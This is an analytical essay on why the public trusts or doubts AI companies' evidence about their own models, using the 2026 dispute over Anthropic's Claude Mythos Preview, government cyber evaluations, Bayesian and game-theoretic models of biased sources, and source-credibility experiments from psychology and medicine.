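# Public trust in AI companies' evidence about their own models, and its effect on public opinion

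## What AI companies publish about their models, and why people doubt it

Companies that build artificial intelligence also publish much of the evidence about what it can do. When OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finishes a new system, its staff test it and publish the results, usually alongside the product. Government institutes, universities and private research groups also run tests, but they often depend on the companies for access to the newest models. The main publishers of the evidence therefore have a financial interest in how people receive it, and the audience knows this.

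Some of that audience doesn't believe what it reads. A credibility gap is the difference between how strongly published evidence supports a claim and how far the public believes it. People may believe less than the evidence warrants, or more. One possible cause is that people think a company's interests shape what it reports. This perceived publisher bias can affect what they believe whether or not they are right about the company. Such doubt matters in practice if it changes how people see the risks of AI or affects politics.

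### Four forms of evidence, and who can check them

In principle, a benchmark score is the easiest form of this evidence to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so anyone who has the tasks and the model can rerun it. CyberGym, for instance, gives a model descriptions of 1,507 past software flaws and counts how often the model writes code that triggers the right crash. But outsiders often lack the tasks or the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, draws on about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. Some scores come from public leaderboards and others from the companies' own documents, including results on 15 simulated networks that OpenAI keeps in-house. For ExploitBench, a test of attacks on a browser component, anyone could download the full records of each run for every model except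 the one in dispute, the version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that partners were using.

A system card is a long document in which a company describes a model's abilities and safety problems, and how it tested for them. The card for Mythos Preview is 244 pages long. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had never before published one for a model it was not selling. Outsiders can check the card for gaps and contradictions, but they can't repeat the tests without access to the model.

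Demonstrations, in which a company shows a model doing a particular task, vary more in how much outsiders can check. The main example in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The maintainers have since fixed the flaw, so any competent programmer can confirm that it existed, but nobody outside Anthropic can confirm how many attempts the model needed, or the company's statement that the model found nearly all such flaws without human steering. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of a hidden text. Anthropic can later use a hash to prove that it had written the text by April, but until the text is released, readers cannot judge from the hash how serious the flaw is.

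Incident reports describe something that went wrong in testing or in use. They are probably the hardest form of evidence to check, because the company usually holds the logs and often decides whether a report is published. A victim can, however, confirm the part that happened to them.

### Exaggeration and concealment

Some people who distrust AI companies suspect that they overstate their models' power in order to win customers and investors. Others suspect that they play down harm to avoid blame or regulation. If the first group is right, the models are weaker than the companies claim, and if the second is right, they are more dangerous. Adjusting for the suspected bias may therefore leave the first group calmer about AI and the second more worried. A survey that asks only whether people trust AI companies cannot be used to distinguish the two groups.

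When a system card reports that a model has alarming abilities and adequate safeguards, the same reader may suspect the company of exaggerating both how capable the model is and how well the safeguards work.

Most of the attention in 2026 has gone to the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate, but executives' remarks can also feed the suspicion that they conceal harm. *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the OpenAI chief executive's view that the benefits of AI justify accepting some harm. The remark is poor evidence of concealment because Altman acknowledged harm openly, but listeners may still wonder how a company led by someone with this view decides which harms to report.

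### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it generally. Anthropic claimed that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that this model had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The same announcement promised these users up to $100 million in free usage, after which they would pay $25 per million input tokens (the word fragments that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens.

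Some outsiders took the warning at face value. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison published a post titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Others were reminded of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019, held back over fears of misuse, and then released in stages the same year. Commenters brought it up in a Reddit thread, described by InfoQ (2026), on whether the excitement was hype or marketing. Sceptics see GPT-2 as the original false alarm. It is a weaker precedent than it looks, since a company can be right to wait when it does not know how much harm a model could do, even if little harm follows.

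The best-known attack came later in April from Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, who called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing" in the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes his parody of the pitch, "We have built a bomb. We were about to drop it on your head," which continues with an offer to sell a bomb shelter to chosen customers for $100 million. Anthropic had promised to give its partners the same amount in usage. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that Altman granted that some safety concerns are legitimate and that some very dangerous models will need a different kind of release. He objected that fear makes a good argument for keeping AI in the hands of a few. Someone could fully agree with that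 objection and still believe every number in the system card.

OpenAI was restricting its own models at the time. On 14 April, before the podcast, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) had introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer refusals, for vetted security firms and researchers. On 7 May, OpenAI released a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber. A source in Axios's *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described it as roughly on par with Mythos. The charge of hypocrisy, which Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* makes in passing, is partly fair, but the two policies differed. OpenAI sold a guarded version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and aimed its vetting scheme at thousands of individual defenders, while Anthropic had given access to around 50 organisations.

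The public could check Anthropic's claims about the model's abilities against tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body with early access to Mythos Preview. *That Mythos moment*, an account of the episode by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, notes that AISI had run the same cyber tests on models since 2023 and so could compare their results directly. AISI had published its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by 14 April. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, succeeding in 3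 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended system, because its simulated networks had no active defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It also reported that the model failed to complete a second simulation, set in an industrial plant.

Reporters emphasized different parts of AISI's findings. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* led with the completed attack, while Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* led with what AISI could not determine. Neowin wrote that there was still no independent way to verify Anthropic's claims, although AISI's results were already public. Neowin was partly right, since AISI tested the model's skill but did not audit the thousands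 of flaws. A reader's disbelief may therefore depend less on Anthropic than on which article they read.

Later evidence partly supported Anthropic. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos, which completed the company-network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. Epoch AI treats this newer version as the one partners had been using since 7 April. If that is right, AISI's first report measured a weaker model than the one people were arguing about, as did some of the comparisons in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 looked just as good.

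Epoch's review gives less reason to suspect Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to find them. It estimated that the model was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at writing attacks that exploit a given flaw, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The advance in finding flaws is much less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, but Project Glasswing had also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was better than earlier tools.

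### Does danger sell?

The critics' argument can hold even if the companies' claims are true. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also calling it powerful, and investors and large customers pay for power. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* adds that talk of danger supports the idea that only a few firms can build the technology safely, which benefits those firms. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, told Axios that the warnings were "part fundraising" and part "justifying their existence". *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026), on the blog On my Om, criticizes the model's name. In the Greek sense, a mythos is a story that a community accepts without verifying, and the author thinks Anthropic wants that sort of reception. This argument is clever but overstated, given the 244 pages and the government test.

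But companies also have a duty to disclose. Anthropic said it went public because other developers would soon reach the same abilities and defenders needed a head start. Software maintainers could hardly have prepared for a model that nobody had told them about. Paul Keary, who heads the consultancy Teneo, told Axios that some executives may mean what they say. The practice of disclosing dangers also predates the present rivalry. Fast Company points out that OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, already had a section on misuse for bombs and dangerous chemicals.

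Warnings can also hurt a company, since they may frighten consumers and encourage voters to demand regulation. By late June, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026), Anthropic was fighting export controls that barred it from letting foreign nationals use its models, while OpenAI went ahead with a comparable model. Axios could not establish why the two fared differently. Anthropic did not foresee this setback, so it is weak evidence about the company's motives in April, but it does make it harder to see talk of danger as free advertising.

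Nothing AI companies do can clear them of both exaggerating and concealing their models' dangers. A company that warns of a dangerous ability looks as if it is advertising, but it would look as if it were hiding something if it stayed silent. Even a change of course can be read either way. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* that Anthropic put Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general release on 9 June. People who suspect exaggeration can take the release as proof that the danger was never real, while those who suspect concealment can conclude that Anthropic put sales ahead of caution. But Anthropic had written in April that it meant to deploy such models widely once it had safeguards.

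### From believing a claim to acting on it

A woman who reads about Mythos Preview will write to her legislator only if she believes the claim and concludes from it that AI is more capable than she thought. She must then feel concern (worry about harm) and form a policy preference (a view of what government should do). Acting on that preference also requires salience, meaning the issue must matter enough to her to compete with rent or health care.

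Belief in a company's claim about its model may not lead to political action, because any step between them can fail. A reader may believe that the model finds flaws in code without changing her view of AI in general. She may see AI as more capable and be pleased, since the same skill repairs software. She may worry but doubt that government will do anything useful, or want strict rules but vote based on prices. A study that measures one step therefore does not establish the next. Researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of the spread of people's answers, and count 0.1 SD as small. To take invented numbers, if a 1 SD change at each step moved the next by 0.3 SD, a 1 SD rise in belief would change political action, four steps later, by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008 SD.

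That sum covers only one path, and there are shorter ones. A man who thinks Anthropic invented the whole thing may want regulation more than before, because he now believes that AI companies lie. His disbelief breaks the first link but still strengthens the fourth step. A finding that the public distrusts AI companies doesn't show whether such people are common.

Researchers mainly use survey experiments to test for a link between trust in AI companies' evidence and public opinion. They randomly assign respondents to see different texts or videos, then ask them all the same questions. For example, they might show 1,000 people a result from AISI with Anthropic named as the source, and another 1,000 the same result with AISI named. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in other respects, so researchers can attribute any difference in average belief beyond sampling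 error to the named source. With groups of this size, the 95% margin of error is about 0.09 standard deviations, so the experiment could only just detect a small effect. An ordinary poll can't isolate a cause in this way. If concern rises in the month after an announcement, as some 2026 polls might suggest, anything else that happened that month could have caused the rise.

Random assignment also has drawbacks. Researchers choose the text, respondents may read it more closely than they ever would at home, and most answer within minutes. A study of this kind can show that a source's name changes what people believe soon after reading. Researchers have to survey the same people again to learn whether the belief lasts a month or changes how they vote.

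## How a biased source should and does change belief

Suppose a company reports that its new model can break into well-defended computer networks. To decide how far to believe this, a reader needs to ask how likely the company would be to publish the report if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, combines the two answers with what the reader thought beforehand. With C for the claim and R for the report,

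$$\frac{P(C \mid R)}{P(\text{not } C \mid R)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(R \mid C)}{P(R \mid \text{not } C)}$$

The left side gives the odds on the claim after the report. On the right, the first fraction gives the odds before the report, and the second, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the report favours the claim. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, defines neutral news as a signal that is equally likely whatever the truth is. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so it changes no one's belief.

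In an invented example, a reader starts out 30% sure that the model has the ability, which means odds of 3 to 7. An independent tester would report the ability 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 9, so the tester's report raises the odds to 27 to 7, and the reader ends up 79% sure. If the same report comes from a company she regards as a promoter, her belief rises only to 40%. Such a company would publish the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, a ratio of about 1.6.

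She might instead think the claim hurts the company, perhaps because it invites regulation. Such a company would report an ability only 40% of the time when its model has it, and only 2% of the time when it doesn't. The ratio of these rates is 20, so her belief rises to 90%, higher than for the independent tester.

| How the reader sees the source | Chance of the report if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after the report | Belief if no report comes |
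|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tester | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Company as promoter | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Company speaking against its interest | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| Company that could equally be either | 0.675 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.17 |

The last row describes a reader who thinks the company is equally likely to be a promoter or a reluctant company. She ends at 0.48, well below the midpoint of 0.40 and 0.90, because the report also changes her view of the company. Promoters publish such claims much more often than reluctant companies do, so after reading one she is 84% sure that the company is a promoter. An audience in which half the people were certain of each view would average 0.65. A public evenly divided between the two views can therefore react quite differently to the same system card than a public whose members are each unsure which view is right.

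In every row the report raises belief. Suspicion shrinks the increase, and a reader who thought the company would publish the claim whether or not it was true would stay at 0.30. Her belief would fall below 0.30 only if she thought the report was more likely when the claim was false. She might believe, for instance, that AI companies emphasize danger mostly when their products are disappointing. If she put the chance of the report at 30% when the claim is true and 60% when it is false, her belief would drop to 0.18. That view is coherent but much stronger than thinking that companies always boast, and most distrust of companies probably doesn't go that far.

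*The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) starts from studies in which voters came to like a candidate more after hearing something bad about him. Researchers sometimes attribute this to motivated reasoning, in which people defend a conclusion they already favour, but the paper describes scenarios in which a rational voter would react the same way. For example, a voter could reasonably treat an attack by a lobby they oppose as a recommendation.

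The table has a final column because silence is also evidence. Overcoming Bias' *Calibrate Your Ad Response* argues that a person who expects adverts to raise her opinion of a car on average is biased. She can reasonably think more of a car after seeing an advert only if she also thinks less of it when its maker chooses not to show her one. Readers seldom notice the claims that an AI company didn't make, so they may well adjust their beliefs only upwards and end up believing too much.

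### Cheap talk and verifiable disclosure

The example took the company's behaviour as given. A real company chooses its words knowing that readers will discount them, and readers know this. Game theorists have worked out what happens under two opposite assumptions about what readers can check.

In cheap talk, messages are free to send and nobody can verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who must act on it but wants something somewhat different from the sender. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender reports only which of several ranges the quantity falls in. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike.

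Suppose a model's ability is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the company wants readers to believe a figure 0.1 higher than the truth. If readers took exact figures at face value, a company whose model's ability was 0.5 would report 0.6. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, the company would add more, and exact figures would soon be useless.

A coarse report can still be credible, however. Suppose the company says only "weak" or "strong", with the line at 0.3. Readers assume the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "weak" and 0.65 for "strong". A company whose model is at 0.3 would like readers to believe 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to prefer either report. Companies with models above the line prefer to say "strong", and those with models below it prefer "weak". As the company's bias grows the line falls, and at a bias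 of 0.25 it reaches zero. The company then calls every model strong, and readers learn nothing. Superlatives in launch announcements probably work roughly this way.

The opposite assumption is that a company can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. Milgrom analysed a salesman who knows several facts about a product and can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the law forbids it or the customer can test the product. In equilibrium he discloses everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever he leaves out. A salesman with the best possible product will prove its quality. Buyers then know that anyone who keeps quiet has something worse, so the seller of the second-best product does better by proving its quality too, and so on down until only the seller of the worst product has nothing to gain by disclosing.

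Suspicious readers of system cards could get AI companies to disclose everything this way only if they could tell when something was missing. Milgrom's model assumes that buyers can tell, which he acknowledges is extreme, since it amounts to letting the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops this assumption and considers a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones, and buyers can't distinguish this silence from an honest lack of results. In equilibrium, such sellers always withhold some information. AI companies are in much the same position, because outsiders usually don't know which tests a company ran.

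Readers also have limited time. In another version of his game, Milgrom lets the buyer take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes every other fact is no better than the worst one he has heard. If an announcement quotes a model's scores on three comparable tests out of fifteen, a reader should assume the other twelve were no better than the lowest of the three.

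*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most theoretical work assumes either cheap talk or verifiable disclosure. The evidence AI companies publish falls between the two, since outsiders can check some of it more easily than the rest. If readers reason as these theories assume, a company's motives should affect their trust in a benchmark score less than their trust in a statement about how little human help the AI model needed.

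Knowing about a bias can even make a source more useful. Calvert showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes prefer one who shares her leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser is a warning that a neutral adviser can't give. A minister who favours a project learns little when an enthusiast endorses it, but she should think again when he advises against it. Similarly, the promoter's report in the table moved belief by only ten points, but the promoter's failure to make the claim pulled belief down to 0.05, about as far as the independent tester's did.

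Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's idea into a simple game. Suppose a project is worth 2 to a minister plus an unknown amount between −10 and 10, and her adviser, who knows the amount, values the project at −8 plus the same amount. He will say no unless the amount exceeds 8. After a no, she should expect the amount to be −1 on average, which still makes the project worth 1 to her, so she goes ahead whatever he says. The best adviser values the project exactly as she does, because he says no whenever she would if she knew the amount, and only then. By the same reasoning, a software maintainer who shares a company's worry about attacks can use its warnings better than someone who thinks the company's aims are quite different from her own.

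These models all assume that the listener knows which way the source leans, an assumption that fits AI companies badly. A listener who suspects both exaggeration and concealment doesn't know whether to adjust up or down. She can still reason like the reader in the last row of the table, but her answer will depend heavily on guesses about the company that she mostly can't check.

### How people treat sources they distrust

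Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested some of this on Yale history students in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*. They gave the students four short articles on current controversies. They wrote each article in two versions, one for each side, and attributed each version to either a source that most students trusted or one that few did. One article was about a technological capability, whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine. Some students were told that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% had rated trustworthy, wrote it, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% had rated trustworthy. Hovland and Weiss asked for the students' opinions five days before the reading, immediately after it and four weeks later, and disguised the first questionnaire as an unrelated national survey.

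The students learned the facts about equally well from both kinds of source, getting 84.0% of quiz questions right after reading a trusted one and 81.5% after a distrusted one. But the trusted sources changed their opinions much more. Hovland and Weiss subtracted moves away from the article's conclusion from moves towards it, and found a net shift in 23.0% of cases for trusted sources and 6.6% for distrusted ones. For the submarine article the figures were 36.0% and zero. On balance Pravda's readers did not change their opinions, which is how people should respond if they think a source would print the claim regardless. Only one distrusted source, a columnist writing about a steel shortage, moved readers the other way, and the net figure of −3.8% amounts to one student out of 26.

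Distrust also affected how students judged the argument itself. When they already agreed with an article and trusted its source, they thought the facts justified the conclusion 71.7% of the time. When they didn't already agree and the source was distrusted, they thought so 36.7% of the time for the same articles. Someone who complains that a system card is badly argued may therefore be reacting partly to the company's name.

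Four weeks later, most of the difference in opinion had gone. Agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by a net 10.7 percentage points, and agreement with the distrusted ones had grown by 7.4. Psychologists call this delayed gain for distrusted sources the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss suggested that the students had learned the content from both kinds of source but resisted accepting it from those they distrusted, and that this resistance faded faster than their memory of the content. The resistance could fade even if students still remembered who had written an article, as long as thinking of the subject no longer brought the author to mind.

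If the same happened with AI, some disbelief in companies' claims would be temporary. Someone who dismissed an announcement in April might vaguely believe by June that AI can break into computer systems, having forgotten that the claim came from a company he distrusts. But Hovland and Weiss expected no sleeper effect when people associate a source so closely with its position that thinking of one reminds them of the other. A company's claim about its own product seems to fit that description. Press coverage would also keep reminding him of the company's name.

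The evidence is thin in any case. The main analysis rests on 61 students who were present all three times, and they read what a lecturer gave them. Hovland and Weiss also had no neutral source for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether Pravda's name had made an article less persuasive or Oppenheimer's had made it more so. A study that compares an AI company with a university has the same problem if it attributes the whole difference to distrust of the company.

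In two experiments, Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source could be more persuasive than a less credible one, less persuasive, or equally persuasive, and that the audience's initial opinion was an important part of the explanation. Chaiken (1980) distinguished people who work through a message's arguments from people who rely on easier cues, such as who is speaking. Highly involved readers in her experiments responded to the number of arguments, and the source's likability made little difference to them. Security engineers may therefore care less than casual newspaper readers about who published a test result, if the publication includes enough detail for them to evaluate it.

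A source's suspected bias may affect belief more when the source is an expert. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked people to value hypothetical used cars, using estimates from friends of the buyer, friends of the seller and neutral parties with varying knowledge of mechanics. The more expert the source, the more its bias affected the valuation. In their model, people correct an estimate for the source's bias and then give it a weight that depends mainly on expertise. Suppose a reader subtracts $1,000 from an estimate by the seller's friend. Her valuation falls by $600 if she gives the friend a weight of 0.6, and by $200 if she gives him 0.2. AI companies know more about their own models than anyone else does, so on Birnbaum and Stegner's account, suspicion about the companies' motives should move opinion more than the same suspicion about an ill-informed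 commentator.

### Arguing against interest, and two kinds of bias

In the case where belief rose to 0.90, the company had said something that hurt it. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams tested the persuasiveness of such statements in a well-known 1966 study. According to the account in Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. Presumably listeners could think of few reasons for him to say so except that he believed it.

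Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, lists that study with eight others in which speakers who took unexpected positions generally seemed more honest and expert, and persuaded more people. She adds that the effect did not always appear, and that few researchers had measured what the audience expected. In another experiment she cites, by Koeske and Crano, a speaker who took the expected side lost a little credibility but persuaded as well as a speaker about whom the audience had no expectations. On that evidence, people reward a statement against interest more reliably than they punish a self-serving one.

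An AI company gains credibility from a statement against its interests only if the audience sees that the statement hurts the company, and some people take warnings of danger for advertising. An admission that a new model performed worse than its predecessor has no obvious promotional use, so it should persuade more people. Wood raises another possible limit. If a claim is very far from what a listener already thinks, she may suspect a hidden motive rather than accept that the facts compelled it, even if it seems to hurt the speaker. A person who considers chatbots glorified autocomplete could respond this way to a company's most alarming findings.

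People can also suspect a source for two different reasons. Wood's thesis describes an experiment she ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken, published in 1978, about a fictional dispute over river pollution. A town's main employer could either overhaul its waste disposal at once, at some financial risk, or change slowly and perhaps ruin the river permanently. Participants read a speech for the environmental side by a lawyer who was running for mayor. Some learned that he had worked with environmental interests, and others that he had worked with industry. The experimenters also varied whether he spoke to the company's workers or to an audience of environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

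Participants suspected a lawyer with an environmental past of knowledge bias, meaning that he saw only part of the truth. They considered him sincere, but he persuaded them less than a lawyer who had come from industry and reached the same conclusion. When the lawyer told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, participants suspected reporting bias instead, meaning that he might know the truth but would not state it honestly. They considered him insincere, and he persuaded them less than when he said the same thing to an unfriendly audience.

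Under Bayes' rule, suspecting a company of sincere error has the same kind of effect as suspecting it of lying. An engineer who has spent years among people convinced that AI is about to transform the world may sincerely report an ability that a model lacks, and a marketing department may report the same ability knowing that the model lacks it. Either possibility makes the report more likely when the claim is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio. The remedies differ, because heavy penalties for false statements would help deter the marketing department but would not correct the engineer, who believes what he writes. Outside tests can help with both problems, provided that the testers choose what to test and are free to publish. A survey question about whether companies are honest would pick up suspicion of lying but might miss doubts about sincere error.

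### Distrust as a reason to worry

So far distrust has only weakened the effect of what companies say. Research on how people perceive risk suggests that distrust can also make a company's warning about a technology more alarming, because the company that issues the warning is often also responsible for keeping the technology safe. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that much of the public's fear of technologies such as nuclear power comes from distrust of the people who manage them, and that trust is easier to destroy than to build. When he asked students how imaginary news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers, they generally rated bad news as having a larger effect than good news.

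Michael Siegrist, a Swiss researcher on risk perception, has reviewed the studies that followed. He explains the link by saying that most people can't assess a complicated technology themselves, so they rely on their trust in those who run or regulate it. People who trust the managers tend to see smaller risks and larger benefits, and the connection is weaker for hazards that people already understand. Few people can judge how dangerous a frontier AI model is, so trust should matter a good deal here. But much of this evidence is correlational, and cause and effect could be reversed, because people who already dislike a technology may distrust its makers for that reason.

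The two predictions are compatible. In a crude model, a person's concern is the probability that a dangerous ability exists multiplied by the probability that the company would mishandle it. Imagined readers A and B both start out 30% sure that the ability exists. Reader A treats the company like the independent tester in the table and puts the chance of mishandling at 10%. The company's warning raises her belief in the ability to 79% and her estimate of the chance of harm from 3% to about 8%. Reader B thinks the company is a promoter and puts the chance of mishandling at 40%. The warning raises his belief only to 40% and his estimate of the chance of harm from 12% to 16%. It adds slightly less to his concern than to hers (4 percentage points against 5), but he still ends up twice as worried.

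Distrust doesn't always increase concern. If the second reader had put the chance of mishandling at 15%, he would have ended at 0.06, less worried than the first reader. With these numbers, distrust halves belief in the ability, so it increases concern after a warning only if it also roughly doubles the perceived chance of mishandling. People who dismiss AI companies as salesmen with an ordinary product may well not double it, since they see little to mishandle. Those who suspect concealment probably more than double it, and they will also discount the company's assurances that its safeguards work.

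In this example, a survey experiment would show that the warning moved the distrustful reader less. An ordinary poll would show that he was the more worried of the two, because it would also measure the worry he had before the warning.

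## Experiments that change who the source is

The strongest experiments that change only a source's name come from medicine. Doctors often have to judge a new drug from research its maker paid for, which is much the same problem as judging an AI model from its company's own account.

### Drug trials and who paid for them

Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, asked 269 American specialists in internal medicine to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers randomly varied each trial's rigour (high, medium or low) through features such as blinding, sample size, dropout rate and length of follow-up. They separately randomised the funding disclosure, so that a summary named the National Institutes of Health (NIH, the US government's medical research agency), a drug company or no funder.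 The physicians then rated how rigorous the trial was, how confident they were in its results and how willing they were to prescribe the drug.

The physicians took a trial's methods into account. MDedge, a news service for doctors, reports that they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after reading about a low-rigour trial than a medium-rigour one. Industry funding had almost as large an effect. They were 32% less likely to prescribe a drug when a drug company had funded the trial than when the summary named no funder, and half as likely as when the NIH had funded it. These figures compare odds, so if half of the physicians would have prescribed a drug when the summary named no funder, about 40% would have done so when it named a drug company.

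Unlike Hovland and Weiss, Kesselheim and colleagues included a neutral comparison, in which the summaries mentioned no funder. Measured in log odds, a little over half of the gap between industry and NIH funding was a penalty for industry, and the rest was a bonus for the NIH. If the same were true of AI, comparing a company only with a government institute would make distrust of the company look almost twice as large as it is.

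The discount was about the same for strong trials as for weak ones, Kesselheim explained in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2012). This fits poorly with the theory of verifiable disclosure, which implies that readers should worry less about a source's motives when they can check its evidence. Kesselheim and colleagues thought the physicians were mistaken. They argue that a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than its funding, in a passage quoted by the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), a post on the website of the journal that published the study, defends the physicians.

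The physicians have a good case. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a paper on a similar experiment, cites several studies in which industry-funded trials reached positive conclusions more often than other trials. It also cites internal documents, made public through lawsuits, that showed companies reporting favourable results selectively. Good methods protect a single trial from bias, but they don't reveal the trials a company left out, so a reader who mainly suspects omission has reason to discount strong and weak trials alike. Benchmark scores have the same weakness, because a company can leave out unfavourable scores even when outsiders can rerun the ones it publishes.

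Two features of the experiment probably made the measured discount larger than funding alone would have. The version with industry funding also gave the lead author a financial tie to the company, according to NEJM Clinician, so some physicians may have been reacting to that tie. AI companies are even closer to their evidence, since their own employees run many of the tests and write the system card. The physicians also knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosure, so some may have wanted to appear sceptical.

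Other doctors have reacted much less. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* describes a randomised study in which Dutch psychiatrists read about a fictitious antipsychotic drug. Disclosing industry funding made no detectable difference to how reliable or relevant they thought the results were, though they read the trial more critically when it reported a positive outcome. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* describes an experiment that found no evidence that disclosure greatly changed general practitioners' confidence in a trial's conclusions, though it couldn't rule out a small effect.

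Most physicians say they would discount findings from a source with a conflict of interest, according to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*. The Dutch researchers noted that their psychiatrists' attitudes to the drug industry poorly matched their judgement of the trial. People may claim more scepticism than they apply. Someone who tells a pollster that he doesn't believe what AI companies publish could still believe their next announcement about as readily as he would if it came from anyone else.

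### Mixed partnerships, safeguards and disclosure

Company evidence often reaches the public with another organisation's name attached. Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, tested how people see such arrangements. In the first of three experiments, they described a planned study of the health risks of trans fats to 526 Americans recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The research team consisted of one or more of four organisations: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists (a non-governmental organisation). This gave 15 possible teams. Participants rated how fair the research would be, including whether the partners would hide findings that didn't suit them.

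Across the three experiments, having an industry partner clearly damaged people's view of the research. People who expected a study to be unfair were also less willing to accept it as a legitimate source of knowledge. Besley and colleagues had chosen Kellogg's as the partner because people in a pre-test viewed it more favourably than similar companies, so a good reputation didn't remove the problem.

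This could matter for government tests of AI, because readers who see the AI Security Institute's early access to Mythos Preview as a partnership with Anthropic may extend some of their distrust of the company to the institute. But Besley's participants judged a plan with no results, so the experiment measured what they expected of the researchers, not whether they would believe a finding. Besley and colleagues also excluded people who couldn't correctly identify the partners, which would rule out many newspaper readers.

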